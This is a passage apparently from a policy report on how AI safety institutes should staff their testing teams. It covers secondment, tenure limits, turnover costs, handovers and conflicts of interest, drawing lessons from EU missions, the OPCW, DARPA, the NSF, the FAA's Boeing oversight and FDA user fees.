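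The conversion of vacant posts, or a greater effort by governments, is a more likely cause of the rise than the six-year cap. If the two-year transition began in mid-2025, most long-serving staff can stay until mid-2027, so the cap is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

The share of seconded staff can also rise because contracted staff leave. If 75 contracted staff had left at the end of 2024 and nobody had replaced them, the seconded share would have reached 70% with no additional secondees. An institute that sets a target for its share of seconded staff should therefore publish its occupancy rate alongside the target.

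### The case for contracted staff

Contracted staff stay on, so they know why earlier attempts failed and where the files are. SIPRI found that they hold much of the missions' institutional memory. The EEAS describes them as usually highly qualified and accepts that missions will need them for the foreseeable future. People who worked with the missions told researchers for SIPRI's January study that secondees left just as the two sides had got to know each other and built a good working relationship.

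But staff who stay may also want the mission to continue. In its February study, SIPRI interviewed 18 officials and mission staff to find out why so few missions end. Seven of the 13 missions were more than ten years old, and the EU had not deliberately closed one since 2016. The Niger mission closed only because the country's military rulers expelled it in December 2023. Contracted staff settle in and develop personal reasons to keep a mission going, and mission reports tend to emphasise courses held and equipment donated rather than problems.

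But SIPRI's evidence suggests that missions persist mainly because of how EU governments make decisions. Governments must agree unanimously to extend or end a mission, and each tends to support the others' favourites in return for support for its own. One determined government can usually keep a mission going. Reviews often arrive only three to seven months before a mandate expires, which is too late to arrange a handover, so governments renew it. Secondment can make renewal more likely, because having staff in a mission gives a government another reason to defend it. About two-thirds of the international staff are secondees, yet the missions still rarely end, so secondment does not guarantee that an organisation will be temporary.

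The missions that closed in an orderly way could hand their work to another body. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, governments agreed on closure before the formal review and gave the police mission a final six months. A new law enforcement section in the EU's local office then took over some of its tasks. The police mission in Afghanistan had two years to close, but the project meant to follow it did not start until more than a year after that, so nobody was there to take over its work. An AI safety institute faces the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a team of secondees goes home, because someone has to take over the team's tests before the last person leaves.

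### What carries over to AI safety institutes

A quarter of the missions' seconded posts stayed empty, but that does not mean an AI safety institute would have the same vacancy rate. Secondees testing models in London or Washington would not need French or an armed escort, and many would not have to leave their families. DGAP found that governments supplied far fewer secondees to missions in sub-Saharan Africa than to those in eastern Europe, which suggests that location explains much of the shortage.

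The skills required also explain part of the difficulty in filling posts. The missions often struggled to fill posts that dealt with cyberattacks, even though an EU government employs far more police officers and cyber specialists than a mission needs. An AI safety institute needs people who understand both hacking and advanced AI models, and few ministries have any to spare.

The institute also has to compete with AI companies for staff, a problem the missions mostly do not have. A cyber specialist who has spent 18 months testing unreleased models is very valuable to these companies. The employer that lent the specialist risks seeing them resign soon after returning, or not return at all, so it may refuse the next request. Seconding staff from AI companies would ease the skills shortage but create conflicts of interest.

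A more familiar danger is that the lender may want its experts back for its own emergency just when the institute needs them most. During a major cyberattack, a cyber defence agency will want its people back, probably in the same week that ministers ask the institute whether a new model made the attack possible. EU missions face a milder version of this problem whenever a police force is short of officers at home.

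The handover problems of EU civilian missions apply almost unchanged to AI safety institutes. A secondee who specifies a secure computing system may leave before it arrives, and a successor who does not know why the specification excluded a certain chip could approve the wrong substitute. Short-term funding also has the same effect in both settings. A programme that depends on temporary money, such as the US center's technology loan, and on two-year secondees can lose both at once.

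Weak indicators are another shared problem. NIST measures the US center by the number of reports it publishes, which does not measure whether anyone used them. It would be more useful to count the findings that led a developer to change a safeguard or a minister to make a decision.

Secondment is still useful for bringing in knowledge that exists mainly in other public bodies, such as how a military laboratory handles pathogens or which attacks the security services expect. Secondees can also take what they learn back to their employers. Secondment works badly for jobs that mainly require continuity, such as maintaining test systems, running procurement, keeping records and managing relations with developers.

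The sample cyber team, for example, has three groups of six testers and four people who maintain the practice networks. The institute could borrow six testers, three from each of two agencies, and place one from each agency in every group. If one agency recalled all its staff, each group would fall from six people to five and testing could continue. If that agency had also supplied three of the four people who maintain the networks, all the testing might stop.

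### What to put in the agreement

The host and the lender should agree on their obligations in writing before the secondee arrives. These terms mainly address problems the EU missions had.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Length | Fix start and end dates, and decide on any extension at least six months before the end |
| Recall | Require three months' notice except in a defined emergency, and oblige the lender to look for a replacement |
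| Costs | Name who pays the salary, pension, travel and training, and whether the host contributes to a stand-in at the lender |
| Direction | Let the host assign all work during the posting |
| Appraisal | Oblige the lender to use the host's written assessment in promotion decisions |
| Confidentiality | Forbid the secondee to pass developers' secrets or unpublished results to the lender without the institute's permission |
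| Conflicts of interest | Require a declaration of financial interests, and keep the secondee away from tests in which the lender has a stake |
| Handover | Provide at least two weeks' overlap with a successor, and keep all code, test records and purchase files on the institute's systems |
| Return | Guarantee a post at the same grade or higher, preferably one that uses the new skills |

Lenders are likely to resist the limit on recall. A cyber agency cannot promise to leave its best people elsewhere during an attack on the country's hospitals, so the agreement needs to define the emergencies that allow recall instead of banning it altogether. For ordinary shortages, the host can pay part of the cost of a stand-in. This reduces its apparent saving but gives the lender a reason to agree to a second year.

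The confidentiality term is needed even between two parts of the same government. SIPRI found that EU governments rely on their secondees for a franker account of a mission than its official reports provide. Such accounts can be useful to a government that wants the truth, but a developer that shares an unreleased model with an institute has not agreed to share it with every agency that lends the institute staff.

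A director can often spot problems before a posting fails. If most posts attract only one nominee, lenders are offering whoever they can spare. If a lender renews its staff for six months at a time instead of a year, it may be preparing to take them back. It also helps to ask former secondees what happened to their careers, because their colleagues will hear the answer and decide whether to apply. The most practical check is to list the institute's unfinished tests and purchases every quarter, with the person responsible for each and their leaving date. If an item is due to finish after that date, the institute needs to find that person's successor now.

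## How long staff should stay: rotation and tenure limits in technical bodies

Some bodies use a *tenure cap*, a limit on the total time a person may work for them, such as the EU's six-year limit on contracted mission staff. A cap makes most sense in a field that changes quickly. An engineer who has just left an AI company knows how current models work, but five years later has had to keep up from outside. Staff who stay very long may also grow too close to the companies they test, or too fond of the tests they designed.

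A testing body depends on comparisons over time. If a minister asks whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, the institute needs people who ran both tests, or who know exactly what changed between them. Experienced staff also know whom to call at each developer, and they have seen enough false alarms to judge a strange result.

Short stays may not protect the institute's independence. A tester with six months left on a contract has to think about their next job, which could be at the company whose model they are testing. A permanent employee has less reason to please that company.

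Four technical bodies have dealt with this problem for decades.

| Body | Who rotates | Usual stay | Who can stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | Nearly all professional staff | Up to seven years | Language and general service staff; a few exceptions |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Most professional staff | Three-year contracts, normally up to seven years in total | Some inspectors and specialists |
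| DARPA | Programme managers | Three to five years | Support staff and contractors |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Scientists on loan from universities | One or two years, at most four | Permanent programme officers and administrators |

### Chemical weapons inspectors and the seven-year rule

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons sites to check that countries are obeying the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 1999 its member states made it a "non-career organisation", in which most staff may serve for only seven years. The OPCW (2003) later set the average turnover at one-seventh of these staff a year and gave the director-general until the end of 2009 to bring everyone within the limit.

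CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, notes that the rule has made it harder to keep certain skills. Member states also have a political reason to like turnover, because each departure opens a post that someone from another country might fill.

The OPCW twice allowed exceptions to the 2009 deadline. In its *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006), member states let the director-general keep some people until April 2012, as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) then extended this power to April 2016, describing the extension in the same words. From 2014, member states also allowed the director-general to rehire former inspectors, and they have renewed that permission four times.

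The rule caused the most trouble in 2023, when 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their tenure, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). One likely reason for the cluster is that the earlier exceptions ended in 2016. If the OPCW replaced many long-serving inspectors at about that time, their successors would have reached seven years in 2023.

The pandemic made the losses harder to absorb, because junior inspectors had gone on fewer inspections and were less ready to take over. Under a tenure cap, years of service count toward the limit even if staff had little chance to learn during them. AI testers would have the same problem if their institute lost access to new models for a long period.

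Member states responded with three separate exceptions.

| Decision | Who benefits | Extra time | Limit at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Current staff | One year at a time, up to three years | 10 posts |
| November 2024 | Former inspectors | Up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| March 2025 | Former staff | Another seven years, once only | 20 posts |

Under the 2024 decision, the director-general can rehire an inspector only when no other qualified candidate is available. The OPCW (2025) normally requires a break of at least three years before someone returns for a second seven-year term. The OPCW (2023) allows an extension only when a particular function or project needs continuity, and only for staff with excellent conduct, performance and knowledge management. An AI institute could copy the knowledge management condition, which gives staff who want to stay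 a reason to write down what they know and train colleagues.

Member states also took a long time to agree on the exceptions. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) records that some governments opposed general rehiring because it might further disadvantage regions that already had few staff. Member states accepted it 16 months later. A national institute can avoid this delay by letting its director grant a few exceptions from the start.

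The OPCW's member states, which made its tenure policy, conceded in 2023 that the policy may limit how well staff can carry out the organization's mandate. Their decisions contain no measure of whether inspections got worse. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records only that governments "considered and noted" the director-general's latest report on tenure. They planned to review inspector rehiring in 2026 and the wider rehiring rule in 2027.

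### Longer service at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a more flexible version of the same policy. Its founding statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. Professional staff usually start on three-year contracts and normally stay no more than seven years, but managers can keep some people longer when the agency needs their skills. During the OPCW's 2023 talks, several governments cited the IAEA as an example to learn from.

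This flexibility allows long careers, which can leave many people of similar seniority due to depart at about the same time. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, warned that a large number of IAEA inspectors and managers would retire within five years. The seven-year rule later caused the same problem at the OPCW. A director can prevent it only by spreading out start and end dates.

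The UK institute may face a small cluster of this kind in 2027, when the two-year terms of the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's list end.

The IAEA also uses "cost-free experts", specialists whose governments pay for them. They are useful for projects with a clear end, such as developing a new measuring instrument. But a government that pays for an expert influences which projects go ahead, and the agency's own staff have to maintain the instrument after the expert leaves.

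### Rotating scientists at DARPA and the NSF

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has about 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. Each one designs a programme, selects outside teams to do the work and stops projects that are failing. The short term encourages managers to start quickly and makes it hard for anyone to protect a favourite project for decades. Contracting officers, finance staff and technical contractors often stay longer, so they can help new managers get contracts signed.

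There is only weak evidence that short staff terms explain DARPA's successes, as its admirers often claim, such as its funding of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA also has a large budget and unusual freedom in hiring, and no version of the agency with longer terms exists for comparison.

The clearest difficulty with DARPA's tenure limits comes when a programme ends. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office recommended that DARPA train its managers better in passing technology on to users and share more technical data from completed programmes. A manager who leaves when the programme ends will not be there to answer questions about it. This would matter more at an AI institute, because testers often have to repeat the previous year's test, whereas a DARPA manager can start a new programme from scratch.

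The US National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows scientists from universities to help decide which research projects to fund. These "rotators" bring recent knowledge of their fields and later return to their universities. In 2013 the NSF's inspector general calculated that 184 of them cost $6.7 million a year more than permanent federal employees would have, or about $36,000 each. Much of the difference came from matching university salaries. The NSF later asked universities to pay 10% of rotators' salaries and benefits.

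Universities also benefit from lending staff. *Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) found that a rotator's colleagues won more NSF funding after the rotator returned. Rotators may be teaching their colleagues to write better proposals, which is good for research, but the effect also gives an advantage to universities that can spare someone. An AI institute that borrows testers from a few universities should therefore publish as much of its method as it safely can, so that other researchers can learn from it.

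Rotators are also easy to cut, because an agency can do it largely by letting their assignments end, without the legal process of dismissing permanent employees. In May 2025 *Science* reported that the NSF planned to reduce its rotators from 368 to 70 as part of a wider reorganisation. A founder who expects political trouble should avoid staffing any essential team entirely with rotators.

### Temporary staff in permanent EU posts

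Organisations can also end up with a rotating workforce by accident. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024) examined staffing at the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission from 2019 to 2023. In the Commission, the number of temporary staff in posts meant for permanent officials rose from 787 to 2,299.

The EU's use of temporary contracts grew mainly because recruitment was slow. The pandemic and computer problems had disrupted its competitions for permanent posts. The EU's selection office advertised a set of IT competitions in February 2022 and did not complete them until spring 2024. Managers who needed IT specialists sooner hired them on temporary contracts, and the increase was most striking in IT departments.

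New departments relied heavily on temporary staff because they had to start quickly. At the start of 2023, 56% of the staff at HERA, the European Commission's health emergency department, were not permanent. A new AI institute faces similar pressure, so its founder should expect to rely on temporary staff too and plan how to reduce that reliance.

The auditors warned that the Commission could lose knowledge when temporary staff left early, or when people who wanted to stay could not pass a competition, but they did not measure how much had been lost. They recommended that each institution adopt a risk-based policy for temporary staff, and all three institutions agreed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. An AI institute following this advice would ask what would stop working if the person in each post left next month.

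### What turnover costs an institute with 100 posts

Turnover reduces the work an institute gets from each post. Suppose that new employees work at half their full productivity for the first six months and that each post stays empty for three months after someone leaves. If each employee stays two years, the post provides the equivalent of 21 months of full work every 27 months, or about 78% of its full capacity.

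If *T* is the length of stay in months, the formula is:

capacity = (*T* − 3) ÷ (*T* + 3)

An institute with 100 posts would have to hire about 44 people a year if staff stayed two years, 24 if they stayed four and 14 if they stayed seven. Capacity would rise from about 78% with two-year stays to 88% with four-year stays and 93% with seven-year stays. Most of the benefit therefore comes from extending stays from two years to four.

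The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Two-year stays | Four-year stays | Seven-year stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| No gap between employees | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Six-month gap | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| Fifteen-month gap | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| Half productivity for a full year | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Skills lose 5 points of value a year after year two | 78% | 85% | 83% |
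| Skills lose 10 points of value a year after year two | 78% | 81% | 72% |

The 15-month gap is about as long as EU hiring competitions used to take, and The Brussels Times reported that the EU had not met its six-month target. An institute would have this gap if it started a 15-month competition only after each person left. With two-year stays, it would lose almost half its capacity.

Filling posts promptly adds nearly as much capacity as doubling the length of stay. Two-year stays with no gap between postholders give almost the same capacity as four-year stays with a three-month gap. A director who cannot offer longer contracts can still recover much of the lost capacity by recruiting replacements early.

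The original calculation leaves out ageing skills, the main reason to rotate technical staff. In the last two rows of the table, an employee's work loses a fixed amount of value each year from the third year onward. If the loss is more than about 3.6 percentage points a year, four-year stays beat seven-year stays. Two-year stays beat four-year stays only if the loss reaches about 15 points a year. Nobody has measured this loss for AI testers, but 15 points seems too high for people who work with the newest models every week, and 4 or 5 points seems more plausible.

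An institute can also keep skills current by training its existing staff. Two weeks of training a year take up about 4% of an employee's time, and a few months in a university laboratory every few years would teach them more. Training costs less than losing a good tester and hiring another, but it keeps skills current only if it covers methods that staff would not meet in their normal work.

The model also leaves out the time colleagues spend training newcomers. If each new person takes one month of a colleague's time, an institute with two-year stays loses another 44 months of work a year, equal to nearly four full-time employees. The model gives all staff equal weight, although losing 21 team leaders does more damage than losing 21 junior inspectors. However, the institute pays no salary while a post is empty, so its financial loss is smaller than its loss of capacity.

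The length of a contract sets only the maximum stay. If AI companies hire away most testers after three years, an institute with a seven-year cap will still run at about 85% of full capacity and need about 31 hires a year. A director should calculate capacity and hiring needs from how long people actually stay.

### Which jobs should be permanent

Permanent posts suit work that takes a long time to learn, has to stay consistent from year to year, or would stop other people's work if it failed. Rotation is a better fit for work that depends on knowledge from outside the institute, especially if that knowledge goes out of date quickly.

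| Job | Suggested stay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test software, practice networks and secure computing | Permanent | Everyone else depends on them |
| Records, procurement and security | Permanent | Mistakes may appear years later |
| Team leaders | Five to seven years or permanent | They judge unusual results and train newcomers |
| Red-team members and model engineers | Three to four years | Attack methods and models change quickly |
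| Biologists, chemists and other subject experts | Three months to two years | The institute may need them only for certain tests |
| Policy staff from other departments | About two years | They bring current knowledge of what ministers need |

It is harder to decide how long staff who manage relations with developers should stay. They need time to earn a company's trust, but too much trust can make them slow to criticise it. US auditing rules address a similar problem by requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, though the partner can remain at the accounting firm. An institute could likewise keep its liaison staff permanently but move each of them to a different developer every three years.

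Suppose that 40 of an institute's 100 posts are permanent, with an average stay of seven years, and the other 60 have three-year stays. The institute would operate at about 88% of full capacity and hire 24 people a year, almost the same as if everyone stayed for four years. The mixed model keeps experience in the posts where a gap would do the most harm, but it does not reduce the work of hiring.

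In the sample cyber team of 22, the four network maintainers and one leader in each of the three test groups could be permanent, which leaves 15 rotating testers. On the same assumptions about length of stay, the 22 posts would provide the work of about 19 fully productive specialists. If the institute needs the work of 22, it has to budget for about 25 posts. At $454,000 each, the extra three would cost up to $1.4 million a year, and an institute that doesn't fund them may be able to test only two models at once.

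Permanent staff can also be wrong for a long time. If the same person designs a test, maintains it and decides whether it still works, nobody may notice that it no longer works for newer models. Each year the director should ask a tester who has recently joined on rotation to look for flaws in an old test and report what it misses. A newcomer brings outside knowledge and has not yet picked up the institute's habits.

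### How to hand over the work

To leave time for a handover, the director should begin recruiting a successor at least six months before a staff member's known end date, and earlier if the successor needs a security clearance. In an institute that hires 24 people a year, a one-month overlap for each hire uses 24 months of staff time, equal to two full-time posts for a year. The finance ministry has to allow two people to hold the same post during that month, so the founder should ask for this in the first budget.

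The overlap between a departing tester and their successor is most useful when they work together. In the first week, the successor can watch the tester run an evaluation. In the second, they can swap roles, with the tester answering questions. They can spend the rest of the month on unfinished work and introductions to developers. Farewell meetings and long documents are poor substitutes because experienced people often forget to mention what has become obvious to them.

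Test code needs a stricter check before someone leaves. A colleague who did not write the code should be able to run it from the written instructions and get the earlier result, allowing for normal variation between runs. This is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model that was tested, so the institute can keep an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers as a fixed reference. If the reference model's score changes, the cause is the test or the set-up.

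A team's shared records should include the reasons for its decisions as well as its results. For each evaluation, the team should record the exact model version, the prompts and tools used, and whether the safeguards were on. It should also record failed approaches and why it dropped any questions. Otherwise a new tester may spend a month rediscovering that a promising question has two correct answers. The team should keep developers' contact details and correspondence in a shared account, with access limits that protect each company's secrets.

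The OPCW treats passing on knowledge as part of the job for the inspectors it rehires. The 2024 decision asks the director-general to use them for cross-training, contributions to technical databases and "tradecraft mentoring", and to report on how much knowledge they pass on. An AI institute could ask every tester to do similar work in the last six months of a contract. Testers who are asked only in their final week will probably be busy finishing an evaluation.

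Even a careful handover will miss something, so the institute should keep a list of former staff who are willing to help. The director should ask people to join it before they leave. The institute could pay them, under a short contract, for a few days' work a year to answer questions about old tests or join an urgent evaluation. They would need a current clearance to see secret material, and the institute would have to check each time whether their new job creates a conflict of interest. Many of the most useful people will have gone to AI companies, where cooling-off rules may limit what they can do. Former staff at universities or in other parts of government will usually be easier to bring back.

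## Staff and money from the companies being tested

Only a few companies build frontier models, so the people best able to test these models have often worked for those companies, and many will return. The UK institute, AISI, recruits them openly. In June 2026 it told applicants that its chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

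People also move from government to the companies. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions the institute's launch among his decisions on AI as prime minister. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who designed the UK's AI strategy, resigned as chair of a public research agency after an MP objected to his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

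### Four separate risks

The simplest risk is that a tester owns shares in a developer and loses money if a bad result delays a release. The tester may also gain if a rival's model fails, so the conflict extends to tests of rival models. The tester can remove this conflict by selling the shares.

Selling shares in a former employer does not remove a tester's loyalty or hope of future work. A tester may accept a former colleague's explanation too quickly, or go easy on a company that might hire them next year. Someone who left a company angry may be too harsh. An institute can keep staff from testing a former employer's models for a time and have a colleague check their results.

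Testers also learn companies' secrets, because they see unreleased models from several competitors. A tester who changes jobs can help the new employer just by remembering which approaches failed elsewhere. Developers have a similar worry about information reaching other parts of government. Confidentiality rules help, but they are hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory.

Even if no employee has a conflict of interest, the institute may depend on developers for free access, computing or money. A director who fears losing these has a reason to soften a report. The remedies are a public budget for computing, a right of access and a duty to tell Parliament or Congress when a company refuses access.

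### Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs

*Recusal* means staying out of a decision or task because of a conflict of interest. All three bodies rely mainly on general rules for government staff.

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Staff declare relevant holdings; managers must remove actual conflicts, by sale if necessary | Working on a matter that affects one's own holdings is a crime, with exemptions for small listed holdings | Staff may not hold interests in companies under the Commission's authority that could impair their independence |
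| Former employer | Staff declare it; no fixed recusal period | Usually one year's recusal, unless the agency permits the work | Staff report any personal interest, and managers can reassign the task |
| Outside work | Staff declare all paid work and seek approval if it could affect their job | Staff may not take outside pay for their government work | Staff need permission |
| Jobs after leaving | Department can impose delays or conditions for up to two years | Lifelong ban on representing a company to the government on a specific matter the person handled | Staff notify the Commission for two years; it can forbid or restrict a job |

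Neither the UK institute nor the US center appears to have made public a separate conflict-of-interest policy for ordinary staff. The EU AI Act requires the outside scientists who advise the AI Office to be independent of AI developers and to publish their interests, but the office's own testers are subject to the general staff rules.

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* requires people, including secondees, to declare their interests before they receive an offer. Declarations must cover past employers and the interests of close family and friends. The line manager then usually decides what to do, which is a weakness for an institute because a manager facing a test deadline has an incentive to decide that a skilled tester has no serious conflict. Someone outside the testing team should decide instead. The public cannot check the manager's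 decision, since departments publish the interests of board members and the outside jobs of senior officials, but not the shareholdings of ordinary researchers.

The institute's former chair, Ian Hogarth, is the best public example of a strict agreement. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sold his shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies after his appointment in June 2023. He sold them at their price on the date he became chair, so he gained nothing from later events. He also gave up any personal gain from a fifth company, Stability AI. He stayed out of purchasing decisions that involved his investments and agreed not to share non-public information. He remained a partner at an investment firm but had to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope.

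The lifelong ban in US rules on jobs after government service covers only representing a company before the government. It does not stop a tester from immediately joining a developer and helping to improve its models.

### What excluding industry experience would cost

A government could avoid many of these conflicts by refusing to hire anyone from an AI company. But its testers would then never have trained a frontier model, so they would be slower to notice that a developer had supplied a weaker version of a model or that the test set-up was holding back the model's performance. Political distrust of industry can have the same effect as a formal ban. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US center within days of his appointment, partly because of his past work at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*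 (2026).

Suppose nine of the sample cyber team's 18 testers come from industry, three from each of three developers. A ban would leave nine testers, enough to test only one model at a time, since each test needs six. Recusal would keep all 18. Even if all three developers released a model in the same week, the director could run all three tests by assigning each former employee to another company's model.

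That works only if the nine have sold their shares. A tester who owns shares in one developer also has a stake in its rivals' results, and should not test any of the three models. If all nine kept their shares, the institute could again run only one test at a time. Founders should insist on the sale of shares and worry less about past employment. They should also avoid hiring most of a team from one company, because recusal could then leave too few people to test its models.

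### Aviation: company employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, has too few staff to check every design itself, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees. The company paid and supervised them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered a new flight-control program, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing's representatives had failed to tell the FAA about important problems.

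In the most serious case, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew of the test over the next few years, but none told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. Another representative asked in 2016 whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement, and the FAA never heard of the question.

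The system's design made engineers less likely to speak up. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with an FAA contact. A later reform let Boeing appoint and manage these representatives, and put company managers between them and the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about a similar conflict, in which he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass.

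The main safeguard was the representatives' duty to the FAA, which could dismiss them from the role. The FAA seldom used that power, and the safeguard failed on the 737 MAX. Even FAA managers, who were not on Boeing's payroll, sometimes overruled their own experts in the company's favour. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", which is also an argument for hiring people with industry experience.

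Congress gave the FAA more control over the representatives in 2020. An expert panel later held more than 250 interviews and gave the FAA 53 recommendations. It found that a restructuring had reduced interference, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the order of layoffs, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reported that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after reporting safety concerns. The FAA accepted every recommendation in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

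An AI institute that is short of testers will be tempted to let a developer's staff run official tests. The Boeing case suggests that the developer's staff should help set up the model and answer questions, but that people whose pay the developer does not control should run the tests and write up the results. The access agreement should also require the developer to disclose any internal result that contradicts an assumption in the tests, and let the developer's engineers contact the institute without a manager's approval.

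### Drug regulation: fees from the companies under review

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies to review their products. In return, the agency agreed to review deadlines. These fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs, and a company pays more than $4 million per new drug application.

In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that this difference is weak evidence of harm.

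The FDA's review deadlines may have been more dangerous than the money it received from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or given serious new safety warnings than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections but maintained their conclusion. An earlier study by Carpenter and colleagues suggested that extra staff had shortened the reviews, regardless of who paid for the staff.

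The fees come with two safeguards. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and the FDA can collect the money only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level. These safeguards seem to have kept companies from simply buying approvals. They have been less effective at keeping the industry from gaining influence gradually, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates the next set of performance goals with it.

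A compulsory fee could suit an AI institute better than donations. If six developers equally shared the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a limited US center, each would pay about $4.3 million, roughly the fee for one drug application. The legislature should set the fee and divide it among developers by size, so that no company can threaten to stop paying. It should also let testers meet a deadline by reporting that a test is incomplete. Otherwise, the deadline could lead people to take an unfinished test as a sign of safety.

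### Cyber security: part-time experts from industry

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) borrows experts from companies through a scheme called Industry 100. The secondees work between one day a week and one day a month, and all of them need a security clearance. Their employers keep paying them, which the NCSC says maintains independence. The scheme had 160 participants in October 2025, including 43 who joined that year.

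Host managers rated over 80% of the secondees "valuable" or better. This is encouraging, but the managers had chosen the secondees themselves, and the ratings measure only usefulness. The centre gives no figures on leaks or conflicts of interest, so the public cannot tell how well the safeguards work.

The scheme also carries less risk than a similar one at an AI institute would. An energy company's engineer who helps to defend power stations usually wants the same outcome as the government, but an OpenAI engineer who tested an Anthropic model one day a week would take a competitor's secrets back to OpenAI.

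An AI institute could still borrow people from banks, hospitals or network security companies that do not build frontier models. It could also use a developer's staff for general work, such as designing a shared format for incident reports. In both cases it could copy two rules for people lent to a British research funder. UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* requires them to declare their interests every year and bars them from using confidential information from the secondment in their regular job.

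The US center has less freedom to borrow from industry, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover employees of ordinary companies.

### Private money and outside fellows

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST. Companies and philanthropies could donate to the foundation for projects that the US center finds hard to run itself, such as large fellowship programmes and industry partnerships. The center would still need public money for its core work. Supporters have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes.

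A foundation can separate a donor from the officials who spend the money, but only if both sides respect the separation. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a large trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were helping to fund through a similar foundation. A review had found that NIH staff sought the companies' support while still planning the study, and that these contacts cast doubt on its design.

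The safest rule for the US center would be to refuse money from any developer whose models it tests. If Congress wants developers to contribute, the foundation should pool their money, publish each gift and give donors no say over projects or fellows. The foundation should also ask where philanthropic money comes from, because some wealthy donors own shares in AI companies. Fellows could work on general testing methods and leave the testing of named models to public employees.

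Senator Young's bill to write the center into law includes research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government, according to Congress.wiki. Research security usually means preventing foreign governments from stealing or steering research. Such rules could exclude a fellow with undisclosed foreign funding but admit one paid by an American developer, so the bill would need separate rules on commercial conflicts of interest.

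### Security clearance as a limit on hiring

A security clearance is the government's permission to see secret material. Vetting officers look for signs that someone might betray secrets or be open to blackmail, which is a different danger from the one the conflict-of-interest rules address, so a researcher can pass vetting while owning a million pounds' worth of AI shares.

The residence requirements below come from AISI's *Careers* page.

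| UK level | What it normally allows | Recent UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) | Access to sensitive sites or information useful to terrorists | At least 2 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to secret material | At least 2 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top secret material | At least 10 years |

These rules make it harder for the institute to use researchers it hires from abroad. A researcher who has just arrived from California may need two years in the country before starting even the lower checks, and could finish a two-year appointment without seeing secret material. Peter Wallich, the former adviser to the institute, told GovInsider that long and restrictive clearance procedures can keep such experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. The US is stricter and normally grants full clearances only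 to citizens.

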